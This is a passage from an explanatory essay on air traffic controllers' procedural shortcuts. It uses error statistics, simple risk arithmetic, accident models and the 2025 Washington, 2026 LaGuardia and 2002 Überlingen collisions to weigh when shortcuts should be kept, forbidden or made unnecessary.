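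Even with consistent ratings, these shares would be a poor measure of risk. Suppose controllers spend 700 hours in light traffic, 200 in moderate and 100 in heavy, and make 40, 30 and 30 errors respectively. They make 30 errors per 100 hours in heavy traffic and about 6 in light traffic, so heavy traffic is about five times as risky per hour, even though 70 per cent of the errors occur outside it.

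The error rate can rise in heavy traffic even if controllers take no more shortcuts, because they have more pairs of aircraft to check. Six aircraft make 15 pairs and twelve make 66, so a controller who checked each pair equally well in both cases could still miss four times as many conflicts with twelve. To separate the effect of traffic from the effect of shortcuts, researchers would have to observe how carefully controllers checked, as well as count the errors.

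According to the same review, traffic volume was the most important influence on the number of operational errors nationally. Errors were most frequent at around 9 to 10 in the morning and 4 to 6 in the afternoon, in line with traffic. Yet the number of aircraft in a sector at the time of an error generally stayed the same over the years. This may be because growing traffic meant more sectors working at their usual load, which created more chances for error without making each controller busier.

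An analysis of 52 errors from the 2002 financial year compared the traffic in the half-hours before and after each error. In 61 per cent of cases the peak had already passed, and in another 30 per cent it was still to come. Controllers may relax after a peak or still be dealing with problems it left behind, and the traffic counts fit either explanation.

Schroeder and colleagues found that traffic stayed fairly steady from the start of a controller's time on position to the end, so traffic would not explain any extra risk in the first few minutes. About 35 per cent of operational errors between 1997 and 2000 occurred in the first 20 minutes. To judge whether that is high, one would need to know how long controllers usually stayed on position, which was also missing from Bailey and colleagues' figures on handovers. If every turn lasted an hour, 35 per cent would be about what a constant risk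 would produce, but if every turn lasted two hours, it would be about twice that.

None of the studies in the review focused on deliberate departures from procedure, so they can't show whether controllers take more shortcuts when they are busy. Traffic was light in the Austin and Portuguese cases, so pressure isn't necessary for a shortcut. Demand is therefore better treated as one cause of shortcuts than as part of their definition.

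### Operation Air Safety

A work-to-rule is another way to test whether shortcuts help controllers keep up with traffic. If they do, delays should grow when controllers stop taking shortcuts.

Controllers in the New York area formed a union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), in January 1968, and by the end of June it had well over 5,000 members. On 3 July its president, Michael Rock, announced "Operation Air Safety". He said FAA supervisors were violating separation standards to fit in more traffic, and that PATCO's controllers would from then on "go by the procedures in the manual". The blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2008) reproduces the FAA chronology that records the announcement.

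On 19 July, 1,927 aircraft around New York had to wait to take off or land, some for three hours, and the congestion spread to other major airports. According to the FAA's entry for that day, which the same blog reproduced in *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the controllers' slowdown made the jam worse, but the underlying cause was an inadequate, long-neglected system that could not handle the summer's tourist traffic.

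A small change in spacing can cause long delays when an airport is nearly full. In an invented example, 50 aircraft an hour arrive to land on a runway and fly the approach at 140 knots. If controllers space them 2.5 miles apart, the runway can take 56 an hour and nobody waits for long. If controllers start to follow a rule that requires 3 miles, the runway can take fewer than 47 an hour. After six hours, 20 aircraft are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait about 26 minutes.

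Delays can build up in the same way even when controllers don't change how they work. Time's *Aviation*, from that summer, reports an FAA plan to limit Kennedy airport to 80 take-offs and landings an hour in weather that required flying on instruments. Kennedy had been handling as many as 128 at peak times. With that much traffic under the limit, 48 flights would be left waiting after an hour. After three such hours there would be 144, enough to keep the airport busy for another hour and 48 minutes. Traffic would not stay at its peak for three hours, but volume and weather alone could cause very long waits. The article attributes the delays to too much traffic and doesn't mention the union.

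Aviation Week's *Business & Commercial Aviation News From September 1968* reports delays of two to four hours in bad weather at New York's three main airports. A fair test would compare days with similar weather and traffic before, during and after the campaign. The chronology gives the total for only one day, more than two weeks after the announcement. That day was probably included because it was so bad.

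The union may also have done more than follow the rules. Separation standards are minimums, so a controller who leaves 5 miles where the rule requires 3 is still complying. Rock had an interest in showing that the system could not cope and in blaming supervisors for cutting corners. The FAA had an interest in denying that ordinary traffic depended on breaking its own standards, although it admitted that the system was inadequate.

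PATCO tried the tactic again ten years later. Aireform's *This Day in FAA History* records a "work to rule" slowdown that intermittently delayed traffic in the spring of 1978, until the union agreed in June to obey a court injunction. Delays during two campaigns make it more likely that strict compliance slowed traffic, but they are poor evidence of how much controllers normally gain from shortcuts. These accounts also don't report whether fewer aircraft came too close to each other during the campaigns.

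### Why a long run of successes is weak evidence

Controllers can't learn much about rare failures from their own experience. Schroeder and colleagues describe a study of 5,559 American en-route controllers who worked throughout a seven-year period. About 69 per cent had no operational errors in that time and 21 per cent had one. So for most of them, no shortcut they took in those seven years led to a recorded loss of separation.

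Hollnagel's saw operator, a case from H. W. Heinrich's textbook on industrial accidents, had a similar record. The day before he lost his thumb, he could have cited about 1,500 uneventful repetitions as evidence that his method was safe.

His record can be used to calculate an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of injury is p each time, the chance of n repetitions without injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For a small p, that is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

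For 1,500 repetitions, the limit is 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. The operator could be fairly confident that the risk was no higher, but he could not rule out a risk close to that. At twenty boards a day, a risk of 1 in 500 means an injury every 25 working days on average. Few people would accept that risk, but about one in twenty operators who took it would reach 1,500 boards unhurt. Those operators might also be the most inclined to recommend the method to a newcomer.

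None of the 176 errors in the Finavia trial led to a reportable incident. By the rule of three, the true risk of one could still be as high as about 1 in 59 per error. The trial can show that everyday errors usually cause no such incident, but it is far too small to show that they are safe.

Air traffic control requires very low failure rates. In 2005, the FAA aimed to reduce serious operational errors to about three per million operations. To show from experience that a shortcut fails less than once in a million times, a tower controller would have to use it 3 million times without a failure. A controller who used it for 100 take-off clearances a shift, 200 shifts a year, would need 150 years. Fifty controllers could collect the same evidence in three years, but only if they all took the same shortcut in similar conditions and reported every failure.

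The rule of three also assumes that each repetition could have revealed the danger, which isn't true for many of a controller's checks. The FAA review puts readback errors at fewer than one in 100 exchanges. If a controller half-listens to 1,500 readbacks and exactly one in 100 is wrong, only 15 of them test whether half-listening works. Even if the controller catches all 15, the true chance of missing a wrong readback could still be as high as 18 per cent. A controller who misses one may never find out, and so may count it as another success.

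## How shortcuts combine into accidents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 dangerous situations arise and a controller looks for all of them but misses 1 in 100, or 100 situations. A second controller then checks everything the first has passed and also misses 1 in 100. If their mistakes are independent, the second controller catches 99 of the 100 that the first missed, so the pair misses 1 in 10,000.

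Now suppose the second controller trusts the first and examines only one in five of the cases the first has passed. That covers about 20 of the 100 missed situations. The other 80 never get a second look, so the pair misses about 1 in 125:

1/100 × (4/5 + 1/5 × 1/100) = 0.00802

The second controller is as good at spotting danger as before. The first may also relax, knowing that a colleague will check, and start to miss 1 danger in 50. The pair then misses about 1 in 62, which is worse than one careful controller working alone.

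Two controllers can also fail together without taking any shortcut. Suppose that one dangerous situation in 50 is hard to see, and that each controller misses half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each still misses 1 in 100 overall, but a quarter of the hard ones, or 1 in 200 of all dangerous situations, get past both.

| Arrangement | Missed in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One careful controller | 100 |
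| Two controllers who check everything and fail independently | 1 |
| The second examines one case in five | 80 |
| The second examines one in five, and the first relaxes | 160 |
| Both check everything but find the same cases hard | 50 |

A planner who chooses the one in five well, concentrating on climbing aircraft and on traffic near storms, could catch half of the executive's mistakes, and the pair would then miss about 50. This selection wouldn't help with a familiar flight that both controllers have stopped checking. Planners in the Finavia trial noticed few of the executives' errors, and real second checks seem unlikely to be close to fully independent.

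### Holes that line up and variations that add up

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as a procedure, a controller's scan or an alarm, and each has holes. Some holes open briefly when a person makes a mistake, while others, such as a badly placed route, have been there for years. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through all of them.

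Hollnagel explains accidents through resonance, the way small, well-timed pushes make a swing go high. In his model, every activity varies a little from day to day and sets the conditions for others. For example, if aircraft arrive slightly closer together than usual, the controller might shorten the radio calls. A visiting crew doesn't understand one and asks about it. Their question blocks a call from another pilot, who flies on for a mile without the turn he needs. Each of these actions is routine, but together they shrink the gaps between aircraft further.

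If Reason is right, investigators should find at least one barrier that did not work as intended, and closing any one hole should have prevented the accident. Hollnagel would instead expect that an accident can happen while every activity stays within its normal range, and that observers would see the same variations on days when nothing went wrong. He would also expect a change to one activity to alter the others, so a new barrier may help less than expected because people rely on it and check less themselves, as in the fourth row of the table.

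Reason's and Hollnagel's models overlap more than their images suggest. Reason recognised that one management decision can open holes in several barriers. Hollnagel's model is hard to refute unless someone has established what the normal range was before the accident.

### Washington, 29 January 2025

At about 8:48 p.m., a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA), killing all 67 people on board. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the investigation's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, shortly before the report's planned publication in February 2026.

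The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south. About five minutes before the collision, the tower controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which took the jet across Route 4, a helicopter route along the river. He wanted larger gaps between arrivals so that waiting aircraft could take off. The approach controllers had agreed to deliver arrivals 4 miles apart, but the FAA later found that the arrivals were closer than that about 40 per cent of the time.

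The same controller was also handling the helicopters, although the tower had enough staff for a second controller to take them. Ten to fifteen minutes before the collision, he had ten aircraft to look after, felt "a little overwhelmed" and thought about asking for the positions to be split. Then a helicopter left, and he didn't ask. Ninety seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots made 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds.

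Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was then 6.5 miles away. Because of poor reception, they did not hear the word "circling", which might have told them that the jet would turn across their path. The instructor pilot answered almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning that his crew would keep clear of the jet by watching it. The controller approved. The jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south, each visible only as a point of light. Investigators concluded that the instructor had not identified it and probably had another airplane in mind. In the previous year, only 5 to 7 per cent of arrivals from the south had landed on runway 33, the jet's runway, so he had good reason to look towards runway 1.

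The controller meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter later but never did. When the conflict alert sounded, he took about six seconds to respond because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Twenty seconds before the collision, he asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the Army helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The helicopter's instructor said again that he had the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

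| Element | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the alert, the controller asks "in sight?" without saying where the jet is | Controller's shortcut | It was quicker than giving the jet's position and ordering a turn or climb |
| The supervisor leaves the two positions combined | Possibly a controller's shortcut | He thought there was only one helicopter at a time, but he was probably also less alert after more than four hours' work |
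| The controller puts off warning the jet's crew | Neither | He postponed the task and ran out of time |
| The instructor reports the jet in sight without identifying it | Neither | It was a pilot's shortcut |
| The tower uses visual separation as its main way of keeping helicopters and airplanes apart | Organisation's trade-off | It kept traffic moving |
| The FAA keeps the airport's arrival rate | Organisation's trade-off | It preserved capacity at the cost of workload |
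| The FAA keeps Route 4 next to the approach to runway 33 | Organisation's decision, perhaps a trade-off | The route was useful, but the FAA had no record of the yearly reviews its rules required |
| The FAA does not act on its data about close encounters | Organisation's failure | Nobody has shown what the FAA gained by it |
| Static, blocked words and altimeter error | Neither | They were faults or limits of equipment and radio |

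A helicopter at the route's 200-foot limit above the eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33, but the permitted errors in the helicopter's altimeter could add up to more than 100 feet. Of 523 helicopter flights along that part of the route in about 13 months, 260 went above the limit at some point. The aircraft collided at 278 feet, and the helicopter crew's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low.

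In radar data from January 2018 to February 2025, a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 and an airplane came within 500 feet of each other 348 times and within 1,000 feet 4,067 times. The FAA had not used these data to count close encounters before the accident. After a near-collision in 2013, a group of the tower's controllers had proposed moving or removing that stretch of Route 4, but the FAA did not act. It also refused to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, because the term applied to ground movements.

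The arrival rate fits the idea of a trade-off. A 2023 request to lower it went no further because, as one manager put it, it was "too political". But there is no sign that anyone weighed the value of the radar data against the effort of studying them. Calling that a trade-off too would be explaining it after the event, and explanations of that kind make Hollnagel's principle hard to test.

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists the route, the FAA's failure to review it and act on recommendations, and overreliance on visual separation. It then lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear and the tower team's performance under a high workload as additional causes.

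Several checks were meant to keep the two aircraft apart, but much of this protection depended on what one pilot believed he had seen. The controller turned to other traffic because that pilot said he had the jet in sight, and when the alert sounded, he checked by asking the same pilot. The jet's crew could hear the controller's side of the conversation, which would have reassured them too if they were listening. The assistant controller was supposed to watch for conflicts, but combining the positions had increased her workload as well as her colleague's, and she was writing down what the helicopters were doing.

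Hollnagel's model explains much of this well. Tight spacing between aircraft prompted the controller to use runway 33 and also took up his attention, so a jet was more likely to cross Route 4 just when he had less time to watch it. Short gaps, helicopters flying high and early requests for visual separation were all part of an ordinary evening at DCA.

Reason's model better explains the last 20 seconds, when one working barrier would probably have been enough to prevent the accident, whatever else was happening that night. The jet's collision-avoidance system gave a general traffic warning but no command to climb or descend, because its designers had suppressed such commands below 900 feet to avoid nuisance alerts. In investigators' simulations, a newer system that could give these commands down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90 per cent.

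### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026

Late in the evening at LaGuardia Airport in New York, a controller cleared a fire truck to cross a runway where an Air Canada Express jet was about to land. The truck was leading a group of seven vehicles to an emergency on another aircraft. The jet and the truck collided, killing both of the jet's pilots. The times below come from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), which is subject to change.

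| Time (p.m.) | Tower and vehicles | Jet |
|---|---|---|
| 11:35:07 | Controller clears the jet to land | 5 miles out |
| 11:35:47 | Another transmission blocks a call from one of the vehicles | 3.7 miles from the crossing |
| 11:36:44 | Controller asks which vehicle needs to cross | 1.5 miles |
| 11:36:51 | Red runway entrance lights come on; the truck is standing 460 feet from the runway | 1.2 miles |
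| 11:37:04 | Controller clears the vehicles to cross | 4,400 feet, at a height of 130 feet |
| 11:37:07 | Truck's crew reads back the clearance and sets off | 3,700 feet |
| 11:37:12 | Controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then tells the truck to stop | 2,550 feet |
| 11:37:20 | Controller tells the truck to stop again; it is just over 100 feet from the runway at 29 mph | Braking on the runway |
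| 11:37:24 | Collision | |

The controller cleared the truck to cross less than two minutes after he had cleared the jet to land. Visibility was 7 miles, so a full check of the runway and the final approach should have revealed the jet. He may have taken a shortcut by skipping the check and relying on memory, or he may have looked and failed to take in what he saw. According to KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash*, a controller told a pilot 18 minutes afterwards, "We were dealing with an emergency earlier. I messed up," which fits either explanation.

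The crew's readback was correct but gave no protection, because the instruction itself was wrong.

The emergency weakened several checks at once. One of the two controllers in the tower was busy coordinating the response, so the other was transmitting on both the runway and ground frequencies. This was a way of sharing the work, not a shortcut or, on its own, an organisation's trade-off. The emergency also brought out seven vehicles close together. None had a transponder, which reports a vehicle's identity and position, and the surface radar could not tell them apart. The radar showed two targets near the crossing and gave no alert. A system with this weakness is most likely to fail when a convoy is responding to an emergency, which is also when controllers are busiest.

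When the controller first called "stop", the truck was about 400 feet from the runway and moving at little more than 11 mph, so it could still easily have stopped. The man operating the truck's water turret recalled hearing "stop stop stop" without knowing who it was for. He understood only when he heard the truck's callsign, and by then the truck had entered the runway. The red lights had been on while the truck was waiting and stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. It is still not known why the crew drove towards them.

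The tower's staffing may have been an organisational trade-off. Homendy said that two controllers often do the work of several on the midnight shift, and questioned whether that made sense at LaGuardia (Michigan Public, 2026). She also warned against blaming the controllers. Delays had made the night unusually busy, with more than twice the scheduled number of flights after 10 p.m., according to figures from the data firm Cirium cited in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *LaGuardia firefighter heard ‘stop, stop, stop’ before deadly crash*.

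In August 2026, news emerged that the FAA had determined that two other controllers went home an hour early that night, according to ABC7 New York's *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane* (2026). Staff regard the practice, known as the "early shove", as an informal perk, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in The Standard's *Air traffic controllers left early before deadly NY crash* (2026).

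Officials told Reuters that the two controllers who left should have been on duty when the collision happened, according to Fox 5 New York's *FAA looks to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly runway crash*. The preliminary report, however, describes a staff of two controllers as consistent with the midnight shift's schedule. These statements could both be true if the two who left belonged to an evening shift that overlapped with the midnight shift, but that is a guess.

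Going home early removes people who could have checked, which makes it different from a shortcut that only makes a check quicker. If managers knew and let it happen, they were making a trade-off too. If the controllers hid it, the transportation secretary's word, "fraud", may be more accurate. It is unclear what the two would have been doing at 11:37. One of them might have taken over the ground frequency, leaving the runway controller with only the runway to think about, or they might have been on a break.

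The NTSB was still investigating in October 2026, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*, and its final report may not appear until 2027 or 2028. On the facts so far, the LaGuardia accident supports Hollnagel's argument less well than the Washington accident does. Two people running a tower at night may be ordinary, but clearing a truck to cross in front of a landing jet is not something controllers do routinely without consequences. The clearance was an error in the traditional sense, made more likely by the conditions.

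### Überlingen and en-route control

Both American accidents happened close to a runway, where seconds matter. On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided at cruising height near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German accident investigation bureau's 2004 report describes how several checks similarly weakened at once.

A controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, an arrangement management had tolerated at night for years. Technicians were working on the equipment, so the visual conflict alert was unavailable and the main telephone lines were off. Controllers at Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their screens but could not get through to warn him. He was occupied with a late arrival at a smaller airport and noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision. One controller was allowed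 to rest because the night was quiet, and the technical work was presumably scheduled then for the same reason, but each decision made the other more dangerous.

The controller was overloaded and attending to other traffic, so his late discovery doesn't look like a shortcut. Controllers made the rest arrangement as a trade-off, and their organisation accepted it. The early shove was somewhat similar if managers at LaGuardia knew of it.

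The controller then told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. If the Boeing had stayed level, the controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision, although it came too late to preserve the required separation. If the controller had said nothing, the onboard systems would probably have prevented the collision. Hollnagel's model allows for safeguards that interfere with each other in this way. The interference is hard to describe as holes lining up, because Reason's model can include it only by treating the lack of a clear rule about which instruction to follow as another hole.

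### Whether hindsight exaggerates the shortcuts

Investigators who know that an evening ended in an accident look back over it for mistakes, but they would find mistakes on any evening. Observers in the Finavia trial recorded an error about every 19 minutes. If errors come at random at that rate, the 20 minutes before any given moment would contain at least one about two-thirds of the time. Finding an error shortly before an accident is therefore weak evidence that the error contributed to the accident.

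An act can be necessary for an accident without being more common before accidents than on ordinary days. The change to runway 33 was necessary for the Washington collision, because a jet landing on runway 1 would not have crossed the helicopter's path at that point. Yet jets regularly landed on runway 33 without harm, and nobody blames the crew for agreeing to it. A controller's shortcut can be necessary in the same weak sense and attract far more attention, because it looks like something the controller should have done differently.

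The Washington conflict alert stood out only in hindsight. Alerts could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half-hour before the collision, and the system presented every conflict in the same way, however serious. Controllers at DCA often got alerts for aircraft that were already moving apart. Asking the helicopter crew a question while an alarm was sounding seems plainly inadequate now because the outcome is known.

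Investigators concluded that a standard safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and a definite instruction, could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. The controller had about 20 seconds. If the call took five seconds, 15 were left, and American guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to avoid another aircraft. An order to turn or climb would need less time, since the crew wouldn't have to find the jet first. The alert could well have worked, but there was little time to spare, and part of the message the controller did send was lost.

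The findings about the organisation are less open to the objection of hindsight, because people had raised the same concerns before the accident. Controllers had been asking for changes to Route 4 since 2013. In November 2024, two months before the collision, a team checking the tower's compliance noted a few cases in which a controller took the shortcut of telling landing aircraft that nearby helicopters had them in sight before the helicopters had said so.

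Knowing about the collision makes it easier to pick out the important reports among the 520 voluntary safety reports relating to DCA that controllers filed between January 2011 and August 2023. The radar data are better evidence because they show where aircraft came close, and the collision happened in one of the areas where these encounters were concentrated. A committee of the US National Academies has also concluded that the FAA and the Army had not sufficiently identified and addressed recurring collision risks, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). But the committee drew on the NTSB's investigation and also knew the outcome, so its agreement is not an independent check.

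To find out how much the combined positions mattered, investigators would have to compare that night with others, looking at how often one controller had handled 12 aircraft and how close helicopters and airplanes came when that happened. The tower had made part of this comparison harder before the accident by dropping the rule that supervisors must log when and why they combined the two positions. Investigators could not establish why the positions were combined that day.

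## Deciding which shortcuts to keep, forbid or make unnecessary

When a supervisor finds that controllers routinely shorten a check, a clean record doesn't show why they shorten it or whether anything else would catch a mistake. Before just reminding everyone of the rule, the supervisor has to watch the work, then compare what the shortcut saves with the harm it could do.

### Watching ordinary work without blame

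Controllers who fear punishment will do checks properly when someone is watching. Henry calls this "angel performance" in *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) and Threat and Error Management (TEM)*, a presentation for a 2022 International Civil Aviation Organization webinar. He works for the NOSS Collaborative, which helps air traffic organisations run these surveys, and he warns that an observer whom controllers distrust will see no more than an examiner would. Observers therefore don't record names, dates or years of experience. A supervisor who writes the controllers' appraisals is a poor choice of observer, and a respected colleague from a similar unit would probably see more.

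NOSS observers only watch. EUROCONTROL/FAA's *Ensuring Safe Performance in ATC Operations* (2011) also describes the Day 2 Day survey, used by NATS and its Irish counterpart, in which the observer interviews the controller afterwards. An observer who sees that a controller didn't look at the runway needs the controller to explain whether they forgot, were busy or thought it unnecessary.

The Day 2 Day survey looks for good practice instead of errors, in five areas:

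- scanning the screen and strips
- listening actively
- "defensive controlling", which means leaving room in case a pilot or colleague doesn't do as expected
- writing each instruction while speaking it, and reading it back from the strip while listening to the pilot
- keeping the strips in order and up to date

The observer covers one or two areas in a session and rates whether the controller used each practice always, sometimes or never.

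At one NATS unit, managers noticed a pattern of errors in incident reports and blamed it on how controllers handled their strips. When they reviewed the survey results with controllers from the sectors concerned, they concluded that the underlying cause was how controllers scanned both the radar and the strips. A stricter rule about strips would have given controllers more work without fixing that cause.

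EUROCONTROL/FAA also report that, across more than 1,000 sets of data, a unit's survey results matched its incidents "almost exactly". If so, a supervisor could spot a weak check before it caused an incident. But they don't explain how the match was measured, and people who already know a unit's incidents can easily find matching weaknesses in its survey results.

### Comparing what a shortcut saves with what it risks

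Next, the supervisor should ask what controllers do with the time they save. At Austin, the controller saved about five seconds by not asking for the aircraft's position, and he had nothing urgent to do with them. A controller who skips the same question while six pilots are calling may be using the time to prevent something worse. Forbidding the shortcut would have almost no effect on other work in a quiet tower, but in a busy one the controller would have to delay or skip something else.

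The supervisor also has to find out who or what would catch a mistake, and whether they would catch it in time. A colleague who could see the mistake also has to be looking, and has to use different information. When the Washington controller checked on the helicopter, he relied on the same source, the pilot whose first answer had been wrong. One way to find out is to ask the supposed backup whether they knew they were the only person checking.

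A rough estimate of the harm helps even if the numbers are guesses. Suppose a tower gives 50,000 take-off and landing clearances a year, and something else is on the runway for one in every 10,000, or five times a year. Suppose also that a controller who scans properly misses one obstruction in 20, and that pilots, colleagues and alarms catch nine out of ten of those misses.

| | Controllers always scan | Controllers skip one scan in three |
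|---|---|---|
| Obstructions the controller misses each year | 5 × 1/20 = 0.25 | 5 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/20) = 1.83 |
| Those that nobody else catches | 0.025, or one in 40 years | 0.183, or one in 5½ years |
| Time saved each year, at 5 seconds a scan | None | 23 hours |

Skipping the scans saves 23 hours a year, or under four minutes a day. Even if obstructions are ten times rarer than the supervisor guessed, it would mean one uncaught obstruction every 55 years instead of one every 400. Few people would accept that increase to save four minutes a day, so the supervisor can decide without knowing the true rate. When a tenfold error would reverse a decision, the supervisor needs better numbers or a remedy that is easy to undo.

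Figures from elsewhere are a poor substitute for the unit's own. In the Finavia trial, 5 per cent of errors were mismanaged, meaning that they led to another error or to an undesired state. EUROCONTROL/FAA report that 13 per cent of errors led to an undesired state in more than 230 one-hour observations at the Minneapolis and Indianapolis en-route centres. The American figure is higher even though it leaves out errors that only led to another error. The American observers also saw controllers using their handover checklists well, whereas other units often shorten this check.

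### Runway scans at a busy tower

In one of Henry's cases, NOSS observers found that tower controllers did not always scan the runway before clearing aircraft to take off or land. The controllers also spent too little time watching aircraft and vehicles move around the airport.

The observers had also recorded that, instead of scanning, the controllers were looking down at automated messages, many of which they didn't need, and at flight strips that the procedure required them to sort.

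The unit installed a filter to remove the unnecessary messages and gave the assistant the job of sorting strips. It then stressed the importance of watching the runway, both in refresher training and during proficiency checks. The training used accident scenarios and the survey's findings.

The filter and the new division of work gave controllers time to look up. As an invented example, suppose a controller gets 60 needless messages an hour and spends four seconds on each. Removing them would free four minutes an hour, about as long as it takes to scan the runway for 50 take-offs and landings. If the unit had changed only the training, controllers would have had to neglect something else to find the time.

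The estimate in the table suggests that the unit was right to insist on the scan. The filter and the assistant also need watching. The filter removes messages that someone judged unnecessary, but a message that is useless on most days may matter during an emergency. The assistant may have given up another task to sort the strips.

Henry gives no later count of runway scans, so it isn't clear how well the changes worked. Proficiency checks can't show this, because controllers who know they are being examined will look at the runway. To find out, the unit would have to send observers back under the same promise of anonymity.

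### Departure headings without a telephone call

Henry's other case had the opposite outcome. A tower controller sometimes gives a departing aircraft a heading, the compass direction to fly after take-off. The departure controller soon takes over the aircraft and has to fit it in with other traffic, so the procedure required the tower controller to agree the heading with the departure controller first. In about half the observations of the tower position, controllers gave headings without that agreement.

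The unit judged the practice a "safe, efficient workaround" and made the departure headings official in a letter of agreement, a formal arrangement between two air traffic units.

If agreeing a heading takes 15 seconds and 25 aircraft depart in an hour, skipping the calls saves each controller more than six minutes. If a heading is bad, the departure controller can see the aircraft on radar shortly after take-off and turn it. But an aircraft climbing away at 180 knots covers 3 miles a minute, so a departure controller who expected it to go straight ahead, and has other traffic to one side, may have only a minute or so to turn it.

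A letter of agreement can remove that surprise. If it lists the headings that the tower may use, the departure controller knows them in advance and can keep those directions clear without a call for each flight. Skipping the call is then an agreed procedure and no longer relies on the departure controller noticing which heading the tower used. The tower would still need to call before using a heading that isn't on the list.

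The practice wasn't necessarily safe just because it appeared in half the observations. The Austin controller's assumption was just as routine. Henry doesn't explain how the unit reached its judgement, but a supervisor in that position could ask the departure controllers how often a heading had surprised them, and check recorded radar to see how close those aircraft came to others. There would be a good case for a letter if controllers had used the same few headings every day without trouble, but not if they had improvised, because there would be no consistent practice to write down.

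### What the FAA changed after the Washington collision

The NTSB found that controllers at Washington had relied on visual separation to reduce a high workload, according to WTOP News' *‘No more see and avoid’* (2026). Homendy adds that the method's repeated success made it harder for a busy controller to notice when a pilot was not keeping clear.

The FAA stopped visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near the Washington airport in early 2025 and permanently closed the stretch of Route 4 beside it. On 18 March 2026 it extended the ban on visual separation to the controlled airspace around busy airports nationwide. Where helicopters cross the paths of arriving or departing aircraft, controllers must now use radar to keep them a set distance or height apart, according to the FAA's *New Measure to Enhance Safety between Airplanes & Helicopters* (2026).

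The FAA cited two recent close calls, at San Antonio and at Burbank in California. In both, a helicopter turned away from a converging course with an airplane that was cleared to land. The FAA treated these as warnings, which seems right, since by then only that turn was preventing a collision. Someone who trusted visual separation could instead count them as successes, because the helicopters did avoid the airplanes.

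The FAA's *Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026) makes the ban on visual separation permanent from 24 December 2026. The ban applies only when a helicopter or a powered-lift aircraft, which takes off vertically but cruises on wings, crosses those paths. Controllers may still use visual separation between two airplanes. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent*, reports that a companion notice changes how controllers give traffic advisories.

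At Washington, the FAA went further than a ban. A January 2026 rule keeps helicopters out of the area near the airport, except for flights such as medical emergencies, active police work and carrying the president. Under the rule, these flights "should be exceedingly rare" (Demirjian, 2026, *FAA says helicopter restrictions imposed after D.C. crash will stay*). The exceptions don't cover proficiency evaluation flights, like the one the Army helicopter was on when it collided with the jet.

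### What the changes cost in delay

The FAA also cut the number of aircraft that could land at Washington each hour from 36 to 26, and later raised it to 30. An earlier FAA statement gives the normal maximum as 32, so the lasting reduction is between two and six an hour.

According to The Washington Times (2025), 34 per cent of arrivals at the airport were late in February 2025, against 11 per cent a year earlier. Airlines cancelled 7 per cent, up from half a per cent. The ban on visual separation can't account for all of this. Two of the three runways were closed at the start of the month, and the airport's chief executive blamed frequent stoppages for official helicopter flights. The FAA expected that cutting arrivals from 28 an hour to 26, about 7 per cent, would raise the average delay from 40 minutes to 50, according to TTNews' *FAA Slows Reagan Airport's Flight Arrival Rate*.

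The FAA warned that the national ban might force helicopters to wait or take other routes. It added that the ban could disrupt airline flights when a medical or police helicopter needed priority, but it did not estimate the delays in minutes.

San Francisco offers a better measure of the value of visual separation, though the FAA's change there was separate and applied only to that airport. In March 2026, the FAA ended side-by-side landings on runways 750 feet apart, just as the airport closed another runway for repaving. Maximum arrivals fell from 54 an hour to 36, and WTOP News' *FAA reduces SFO arrivals, setting up delays amid runway work* (2026) attributes half of that drop to the new rule. By June, the average delay had risen from 5 minutes to 20, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Delays at SFO Skyrocket Following Runway Closure and New FAA Restrictions*.

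The repaving accounts for part of that rise. CBS News' *San Francisco International Airport runway construction, rule changes* reports that officials had expected the repaving alone to delay about 15 per cent of flights, and the repaving and the new rule together to delay about 25 per cent. By that forecast, the rule would delay roughly one more flight in ten.

Some of the capacity has come back. In August the FAA allowed staggered landings, in which one aircraft follows slightly behind the other, and expected 42 arrivals an hour (Maxwell, 2026, *FAA Announces New Landing Procedure to Speed Up Arrivals at SFO*). With the repaving finished, the airport expects 45 to 48 in good weather (Airways Magazine, *San Francisco International Airport Plans October 3 Return to 1L/1R Departures*). If that proves correct, the rule will permanently reduce landings by six to nine an hour. The staggered landings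 show that there were options besides keeping the old practice or banning it.

### Three policies for shortcuts in general

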